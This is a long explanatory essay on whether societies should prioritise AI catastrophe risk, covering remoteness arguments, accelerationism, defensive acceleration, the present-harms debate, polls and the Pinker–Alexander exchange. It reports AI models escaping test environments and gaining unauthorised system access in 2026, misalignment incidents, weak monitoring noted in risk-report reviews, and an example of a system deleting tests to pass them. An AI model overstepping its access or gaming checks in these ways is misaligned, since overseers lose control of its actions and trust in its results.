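# Whether to prioritise AI risk: the remoteness argument, techno-optimism and defensive acceleration

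## The dispute and its terms

The dispute is about how much money, talent, attention and law societies should devote to preventing catastrophes from artificial intelligence, given everything else they could do with them. The people who warn of such catastrophes include some of the scientists who built the field. One group of opponents holds that the danger is too remote to deserve priority. Techno-optimists hold that worry about safety is itself harmful, because it slows progress that would save lives. Advocates of defensive acceleration accept both the promise and the danger of AI, and would speed up protective technologies first. For years the argument was mostly among philosophers and computer scientists, but by the autumn of 2026 United States senators had joined it.

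### Basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. A virus that killed everyone would count, and so would a takeover by AI systems that left people alive but permanently without a say in what happened to them. A war that killed a hundred million people would not count if civilisation recovered afterwards.

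A superintelligence is an AI system that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. A system that outdid the best physicists, programmers and diplomats in their own fields would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it excels at only one task.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. If a programmer asks a coding system to make a faulty program pass its tests, and the system deletes the tests, that is a failure of alignment. Successful alignment would not remove every danger, because a system that helps a terrorist is doing what its user intends.

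An AI model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A developer cannot recall the copies, and users can train the safety behaviour out of them, so these models matter both to people who fear misuse and to people who fear that a few companies will hold all the power.

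Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a hazard has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people and otherwise does nothing. The expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 lives, the same as for an accident certain to kill 1,000. Philosophers disagree about whether a sensible person must treat the two as equally bad.

### Three meanings of "remote"

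Critics who call AI catastrophe remote may mean that it is improbable, that it is far off in time, or that it is too speculative to estimate. A harm can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A large asteroid strike is improbable in any given century, but astronomers can estimate the odds, and one could come soon. The Sun will almost certainly swell into a red giant, but not for billions of years. Hostile contact with an alien civilisation might happen next year or never, and nobody has good grounds for estimating the odds.

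Some critics of prioritising AI risk argue that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, while malaria and war kill people every day, so effort does more good there. This argument depends on the probability of catastrophe, which is one factor in the expected loss. A defender of AI safety work can dispute the probability, using evidence about what AI systems do and how well their makers control them. The defender can also accept a low probability and point to the size of the loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance that 8 billion people die is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. The critic may then deny that multiplying probability by loss is a good guide when probabilities are very small, and the dispute becomes one about decision theory rather than AI.

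Someone can also think catastrophe is likely but far off, which supports an argument for waiting. Later generations will be richer and will know what the dangerous systems look like, whereas people who start now may prepare for the wrong ones. A high probability of catastrophe does not answer this argument. Its strength depends on how soon the systems will arrive and how long the preparations take. If a danger is forty years away and the defence against it takes thirty years to build, people can wait at most ten years before starting.

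The complaint that the harm is too speculative concerns evidence. No AI system has ever caused an existential catastrophe, so there are no past frequencies to work from, and any percentage may be only a guess. On this view, no such figure belongs in the calculation, and public money should go to problems that people can measure. Pointing to the enormous stakes does not answer the critic, who objects to multiplying them by a probability at all. A defender has to show either that some forecasting method deserves trust in cases like this, or that people can reasonably act without a probability, as a household does when it saves for expenses it cannot foresee. A critic who holds that nobody can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe also cannot consistently call it low.

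In practice, people mix these meanings. Schneier (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, wrote of one faction's "far-future risks that sound like science fiction", a phrase about both timing and evidence. UnHerd (2025) reported that American accelerationists object to rules based on hypothetical future risks. They cite nuclear power, which they say was crippled by regulation after environmentalists made similarly existential arguments. That precedent is a reason to distrust alarming forecasts and to consider the harm of acting on them, but it isn't evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

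### Priority is a comparison

In this dispute, prioritising AI risk means directing money, talent, attention or lawmaking to it ahead of other uses. Someone can therefore accept that the risk is real but deny that it should come first. They might think that other problems are larger, that enough people already work on this one, or that nobody knows how to reduce it, so extra money would achieve little.

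For example, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, which the American magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% placed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not place AI in their top two. Only about 2% therefore did both, so most of those who placed AI in their top two must have had other reasons.

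Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. That is plausible, though some may believe their vote would make no difference. Either way, asking people whether they worry about something produces very different numbers from asking what they would put first. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found the same gap. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the foundation's research placed existential risk lowest among the public's concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships.

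### The camps in 2026

*Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP that eNCA carried in September 2026, sorts the parties to the dispute into camps. The other camps are responding to the "doomers", a label used more willingly by their opponents than by the doomers themselves. This camp includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI; Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The guide also includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Critics call it hypocrisy to warn of a technology while selling it.

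**The remoteness argument.** Sceptics about AI catastrophe think it is too improbable, distant or speculative to deserve priority. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has spent years calling their warnings overblown. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the disaster scenarios are improbable, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society at the pace of earlier technologies. Other sceptics care most about harm that has already begun. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, internetofbugs lists many such harms, including disinformation, sexual images made without consent and faulty facial recognition.

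**Techno-optimism and accelerationism.** Techno-optimists believe that technology, if left free to develop, is the main source of human welfare. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began in 2022 and wants AI developed as fast as possible. Accelerationists argue that AI will save lives, so people today owe it to future generations to hurry. Prospect reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen condemned the cautious in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". AFP's guide lists him with David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Accelerationists suspect the doomers of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Accelerationists' own motives also attract suspicion, because they too make their fortunes from the technology's success. Both sides raise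 money for political campaigns.

**Defensive acceleration**, or d/acc, is a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In a series of essays, he proposes to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of those that help attackers or concentrate power. Faster vaccine production is one example. The proposal does not fit on AFP's map. The "cautious middle" there consists of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which talk about safety while they build and lobby. This commercial posture involves no view about which technologies should come first.

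AFP's guide lists LeCun under the same heading as Andreessen and Huang, which makes it easy to confuse sceptics with accelerationists. A sceptic doubts that AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity. An accelerationist often expects AI to become that powerful and welcomes it, and so agrees more with Yudkowsky than with LeCun about what AI will be able to do. Evidence of rapid progress therefore weakens the sceptic's case but supports the accelerationist's. The two may oppose the same bill to regulate superintelligence, but a sceptic who worries about faulty facial recognition may want strict rules for AI already in use, which an accelerationist will also oppose. internetofbugs counts sceptics and accelerationists as separate groups for this kind of reason.

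Any such map simplifies. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) contrast stereotypes of the AI ethics and alignment research communities with the more complicated views their members hold. Party labels are no more reliable. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon, the right-wing populist, and Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator, took the same side on an AI bill.

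### September 2026

The question became pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The escapes weaken the claim that uncontrolled AI is a problem for the far future, though they do not establish that an escaped model could cause a catastrophe. In July of that year, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

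On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that his chief worry was recursive self-improvement, in which a hypothetical future AI would automatically improve its own capabilities. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10% and added that the company had no concrete plan for controlling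 superintelligent systems.

If Hubinger is right, the danger is neither improbable nor far off. But his figure is a personal estimate, so it does little to answer the objection that nobody can estimate such things. People who already fear AI are also more likely than others to choose a career in alignment, so agreement among alignment researchers is weaker evidence than agreement among randomly chosen engineers would be. Critics offer the harsher explanation that talk of extinction makes a company's products seem all-powerful. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, because he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, as he told Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). His leaving then is evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

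The size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right, either. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the episode with earlier ones. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI, nearly identical to Coxon's, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. The argument had hardly changed, but the public mood had, partly because of data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Lichtenberg also invokes Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true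 warning as easily as a false one. Even so, within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, was preparing a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Opinion polls from the autumn show that Americans are wary of AI, however the question is worded. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) takes its figure from an AP-NORC poll. Few want a permanent halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that respondents preferred slowing development to stopping it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's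 *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

Quinnipiac also found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an earlier YouGov survey, 41% expressed concern that a technology would end the human race. The higher figure does not necessarily show that alarm has grown, because "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker phrase than "will cause the end", and the YouGov question did not single out AI. Asked which worried them more, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In late September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from when Quinnipiac asked the same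 question in March.

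## Too early to act, and present harms first

A critic can accept that AI might one day cause an existential catastrophe and still think that working to prevent it now is a waste of time. One argument for this view is that the danger is too far off for early work to help. Another is that talk of catastrophe draws attention, money and lawmaking away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and fraud.

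### Overpopulation on Mars

The computer scientist Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of the argument from timing in early 2015. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few centuries people may have colonised Mars and may be dying of pollution there, he said, but it is "just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI that turns evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively. He was more worried about AI's effect on jobs.

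The argument has three steps:

1. Dangerous AI is centuries away.
2. Work that people do now will not make it any safer when it comes.
3. The same effort would do more good elsewhere, for instance on job losses.

Ng's argument depends mostly on the claim that early work is useless, and he offers the danger's distance mainly as a reason to believe that claim. Early work that helped might be worth doing even for a danger two centuries away, and there would be no point in working even on a danger due next year if nothing helped.

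He cited machine translation as evidence that human-level AI was far off. Translation systems had "read" almost every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI needed significantly different algorithms. He was probably right, but new algorithms can come quickly. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, two years after the interview.

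By late 2026 "hundreds of years" looked like a bad estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, found that the abilities models need for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell a strong model from a stronger one. Some of the models that escaped from their testing environments that summer were also Anthropic's. None of this amounts to AI that threatens humanity, and the last steps towards it may be the slowest. But anyone who took Ng's timescale seriously in 2015 would not have expected AI systems to be helping to design their successors eleven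 years later.

In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. The institute is among the most alarmed groups in the field, so its forecasts are at the early end of the range.

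Ng later stopped relying on dates. At the end of May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Existential Risk?* (2023), Ng's reply, does not mention centuries. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and that he would talk to people who thought it could. This is a claim about probability, not an argument that it is too early to act. That December he described an experiment in which he gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, asked it to cut carbon emissions, and tried several wordings to get it to use the function. It never did, and instead proposed measures such as a publicity campaign. The result counts against the old fear that an AI would follow an instruction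 so literally that it killed people, at least for one model given a short task and an obviously terrible option. It does not bear on more capable systems that work for days without supervision.

### Whether early work can help

The claim that nobody could usefully work on the problem was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Researchers had no general-purpose language models to experiment on, so much of the work was theoretical. Even some people who took the danger seriously agreed with Ng on this. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion that year on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), one participant who had looked into the matter still thought Ng was right that nobody could work on it productively, in the ordinary sense of the word. Another disagreed, arguing that people who are unsure when AI will arrive should not be confident that they have all the time they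 need.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, answered Ng in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines a superior alien civilisation sending humanity an email saying it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. Nobody would think it sensible to wait for the ships before preparing. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas companies and governments spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He sees a closer comparison in a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

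The email analogy assumes that the visitors will arrive within a lifetime, which Ng denied. He could reply that we have had no comparable warning about AI. Russell's point about Mars does not depend on an arrival date. People working hard to bring something about can ask at the planning stage how to make it safe, and building safety in may be cheaper than adding it afterwards.

Ng's position was also milder than the slogan suggests. When he repeated the line at a conference in March 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to people starting committees to study the question, but did not want to sit on one. That is a reasonable choice for an engineer with other talents, and it is compatible with believing that a few hundred other people should do the work.

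### A worked example of lead time

When people know the date of a danger, they can count back from it by the time a defence takes and start then, but when the date is uncertain, they can only choose what chance of being late they will accept.

Suppose that in 2015 researchers knew that solving the alignment problem would take 15 years of work. Alice is certain that dangerous AI will arrive between 2015 and 2065, and she thinks it is equally likely to arrive in any year of that period. Bob's view is closer to Ng's. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it will not arrive before 2065, and he spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the fifty years. If work starts in 2015, the solution is ready in 2030. The chance that dangerous AI arrives before then is 15/50, or 30%, on Alice's view and 6% on Bob's.

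| Work starts | Solution ready | Chance of being late (Alice) | Chance of being late (Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2030 | 30% | 6% |
| 2025 | 2040 | 50% | 10% |
| 2035 | 2050 | 70% | 14% |
| 2045 | 2060 | 90% | 18% |

Each decade of waiting adds 20 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe by Alice's estimate and 4 by Bob's. So Bob can believe that the danger is probably a long way off and still have a reason to want some people to start now. How many people should start depends on the resources the work would take. Avoiding a rise of four percentage points would justify paying the salaries of a hundred researchers, but it might not justify diverting a tenth of the world's scientists.

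Waiting for a clear warning, as Bob might prefer, works only if the warning comes at least 15 years ahead, because the solution takes that long. If it comes five years ahead, the solution will be ten years late, however improbable an early arrival had seemed.

The example leaves out the best argument for waiting, which is that later work may go faster. If researchers who start in 2025 have real systems to study and need only five years, they finish in 2030, the same year as if they had started in 2015. Waiting doesn't postpone the result if it shortens the work by as much as the delay. Some alignment research fits this description, since experiments that take an afternoon in 2026 were impossible in 2015. Other tasks don't shorten this way. It takes years to train a generation of specialists or negotiate a treaty, and some research has to wait for the results of earlier research.

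The philosopher Toby Ord set out considerations of this kind in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. People who work closer to the time of the danger can see the threat more clearly and aim at the right thing. Early work is better for setting a field's direction, which becomes harder to change as the field grows. Learning and recruitment are also better done early, because researchers can use a skill in every year after they acquire it and early members can attract others. On this account, Ng's doubts apply mostly to narrow technical fixes for systems nobody has designed yet, and much less to building up a group of competent people.

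Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked with Ord at Oxford, argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that people should give extra weight to the possibility that AI comes soon, even if they think it unlikely. Only people working now can help if the danger comes soon, whereas if it comes late, many more people will have worked on it and one person's work today will make little difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger comes in ten years, when 100 researchers will have prepared for it, and an 80% chance that it comes in forty, when 10,000 will have. Suppose also that doubling the number of researchers halves the value of adding one more. Then an extra person preparing for the early date is worth 0.2/100, or 0.002, which is 25 times the value of one preparing for the late date (0.8/10,000, or 0.00008).

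The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that later generations will take the problem seriously. If they won't, lasting work becomes more valuable, whatever date it is meant for. Ord later argued in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence cannot establish when AI will transform the world. He thinks this matters most for what people do collectively, because a community can support some projects that are useful only if AI comes soon and others that are useful only if it comes late.

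### Low risk in July 2026

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which covers February to July of that year, assesses how dangerous existing AI systems are. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low" and gives the previous rating as "very low".

METR reviewed that judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

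This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They criticised the company's reasoning freely, so they probably did not agree with its rating out of politeness.

Sceptics can fairly cite the review, because outsiders who distrusted the company's safety case still thought its models probably could not cause a catastrophe. Ng would have predicted the same of AI in any year this century. But the reason METR gave supports starting early. If people are safe mainly because the models are not yet capable enough, that protection will run out as the models improve, unless somebody has built a replacement by then.

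The models were improving quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself, this time with extensive access to the company's private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, so a judgement about July may not hold for long. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over months.

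Nobody knows how long the replacement will take, either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), thought most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. If he is right, good behaviour in today's models does not prove that the problem is solved. Ng's complaint that there was nothing productive to work on no longer holds. Cotra noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026.

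### Harms that have already begun

Ng's 2023 reply also endorsed the argument about present harms. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who called AI doomsaying a huge distraction from the technology's real harms. She listed discrimination, surveillance, pollution of the information ecosystem, data theft and the exploitation of workers. Ng added that no nuclear power has publicly considered letting AI launch nuclear weapons on its own, and that regulators who spend time preventing this have less time for data privacy, transparency or antitrust law.

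Many researchers and campaigners made the same complaint that year. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google forced her out, joined Bender and two colleagues in a statement against the open letter that called for a six-month pause. They wrote that the harms come from people and companies that deploy automated systems today, and that visions of an AI apocalypse distract from holding them to account. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a committee of Britain's House of Lords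 called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though the committee could not rule out catastrophe.

Proponents of putting present harms first argue that extinction, because it is dramatic, draws a large share of people's limited attention. Legislators and funders follow that attention, they say, so victims of faulty facial recognition or automated fraud get less help than they otherwise would. Some critics add that talk of godlike machines raises investment in AI and gives technology executives more say in how governments regulate it.

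*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. More investment need not draw effort away from present harms. The paper concedes that executives who lobby for self-regulation could well draw effort away from those harms, but it questions whether they owe their prominence to talk of extinction. Companies also have commercial reasons to care about immediate harms, which damage their brands.

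### What headlines do to people's concerns

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, committing to a plan of analysis before they saw the results. Participants read news headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or stressed its potential benefits. The researchers then compared how concerned each group was about different risks.

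People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The catastrophic headlines made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. If alarm about extinction directly displaced other worries, concern about present harms should have fallen, and the sample was large enough that the researchers would probably have detected a large drop. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

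The experiments do not settle the question, partly because they exposed people to only a few headlines. Years of coverage might affect people differently, for instance by changing which stories editors commission. More importantly, a person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about fraud, but a ministry that spends a million pounds on one cannot spend the same million on the other. The poll in *The Argument* found a similar gap between what voters fear and what they would put first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against the simple claim that extinction risk distracts individuals from present harms, but one that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

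Warnings of catastrophe may also compete poorly for attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation, but that concern rose when people heard about job losses, damaged relationships or mental health. They wrote before news of Coxon's resignation reached 100 million people, so their finding may be out of date. If it still holds, campaigners against present harms have the stronger message.

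### Searches, grants and laws

The spring of 2023 was a natural test of whether attention to catastrophic AI risk crowds out concern about present harms. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the pause letter followed a week later, and by June the news media were widely covering extinction risk. If crowding out occurs, interest in present harms should have fallen over those months.

Google searches show little sign that concern about existential risk drew attention away from present harms. People searched for Bender, Gebru, Whittaker and other critics at least as often during and after the wave of interest in existential risk as before it, and searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. A simple statistical model of searches from January 2022 onwards, controlling for general interest in AI, had mixed results. When interest in existential risk was one standard deviation higher, interest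 in the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group against biased AI, was about 0.3 standard deviations higher and interest in copyright was about 0.3 lower. For most other topics, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These data are weak evidence, for the reason *Examining Popular Arguments* gives about investment. The success of chatbots raised interest in everything to do with AI, so searches for algorithmic bias could have grown even if talk of extinction slowed their growth. The model is meant to correct for this, but it can correct only for what search data measure.

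Grants and pledges made in 2023 also make a collapse in funding for work on present harms implausible. That year the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large American funders, made major grants to organisations that do this work, including the Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's institute. Some of these grants came well after the spring. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to such work, though they did not say over what period. There could still be a slower effect, because foundations take months to decide on a grant and may take years to change their priorities. Lists of grants also leave out the applications that funders turned down.

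President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 is the best evidence from policy against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It followed months of such talk, yet it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive", though she had warned that month that existential fears shift resources and legislative attention. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights.

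Britain's AI Safety Summit, held a few days after the order, fits the complaint better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered issues related to existential catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation. That division of labour is sensible as long as those processes do address them, but otherwise the summit drew attention away from present harms.

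An executive order can also be any length, whereas a legislature sits for a fixed number of days and passes few laws. Introducing a bill takes little effort. To find out whether concern about extinction displaces work on fraud in a parliament, somebody would have to compare committee hours, the work of specialist staff and the bills that passed, and then estimate what would have happened without the alarm about extinction. Search figures and follower counts cannot replace that comparison. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that influential AI governance agendas can overlook well-documented social and environmental harms. Their claim is about institutions, so a survey of individuals cannot refute it.

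### Whether the two causes compete

Some work addresses both present harm and future catastrophe, so the two don't always compete as the distraction argument implies. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI already in use can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country will cope worse with an engineered pandemic if disinformation has left it unable to agree on basic facts. Requiring companies to report serious incidents could help both victims of AI-assisted fraud and researchers who study models that evade control.

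Specialists do not divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three kinds of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems each had 21.6%. None of the 24 risks came close to a majority, and the top five include both harms that have begun and ones that people fear.

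In other cases the causes do compete. A law that applies only to the few most powerful models does nothing about a police force's facial-recognition software, and a researcher who spends a year on controlling superintelligence does not spend it on biased hiring tools. But moving effort from one cause to another can be justified. Doctors are right to leave patients with sprained ankles to treat patients with heart attacks. Bender and Whittaker think that prioritising AI catastrophe is more like leaving real patients for imaginary ones. Whether they are right depends on how probable the catastrophe is, which evidence about attention cannot establish.

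## The argument that catastrophe is too improbable

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. In the autumn of 2026 he defended that view in an exchange of open letters with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*.

The exchange began on 20 September, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks formal debates are a poor way to find the truth, but he stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander (2026) replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In November, Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, where he noted that Alexander had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five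 and one in three.

Alexander and Pinker agree on more than the tone of their letters suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, points out that both think AI is dangerous and favour regulation. They disagree about whether AI could realistically cause extinction.

### Intelligence as a set of mechanisms

Pinker first objects to the idea of intelligence behind the warnings. He thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity, of which animals have a little, clever humans have more and a future AI will have so much that it knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and however clever it is, it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

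Pinker had worked out this view four years earlier, in an essay that Aaronson (2022) published with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist who was then about to spend a year on AI safety at OpenAI. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. An intelligent basketball strategy for winning, for example, would be stupid if the team were trying to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so engineers will keep building better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

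A month later, in Aaronson's sequel, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that machines can fly and see X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and that scaling up steroids doesn't bring anyone closer to having Superman's powers.

Alexander answers that he does not need a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no compelling reason to expect this to happen just below human level. He also argues that mental abilities tend to go together. Psychologists call the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests *g*, and researchers have found similar factors in rats and primates.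 Alexander says that, across generations of AI models, those that translate best are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in either.

Pinker had already rejected the appeal to *g* in Aaronson's sequel. He thinks *g* is useful for comparing people but irrelevant to AI, and he likened it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine may well also have a good sound system, but the rating does not explain how engines work or help anyone build a "supervehicle". He added that if high IQ scores were enough, superintelligence would have arrived in the 1970s, when simple programs could already recall strings of digits far better than people.

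The comparison with cars does not fit AI models very well. Enlarging a car's engine does not improve its sound system, whereas developers have improved translation, programming and forecasting together by training larger models on more data. Some abilities may still lag behind others, and Pinker is right that no machine will be omniscient. But a machine would not need to be omniscient to take over, and one that outdid the best humans at hacking, persuasion, weapons design and planning would be dangerous even if it could not do housework.

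Aaronson made a similar point with a thought experiment about an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If there were also sped-up versions of other great thinkers, and thousands of copies of each, they would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth, whatever people called them.

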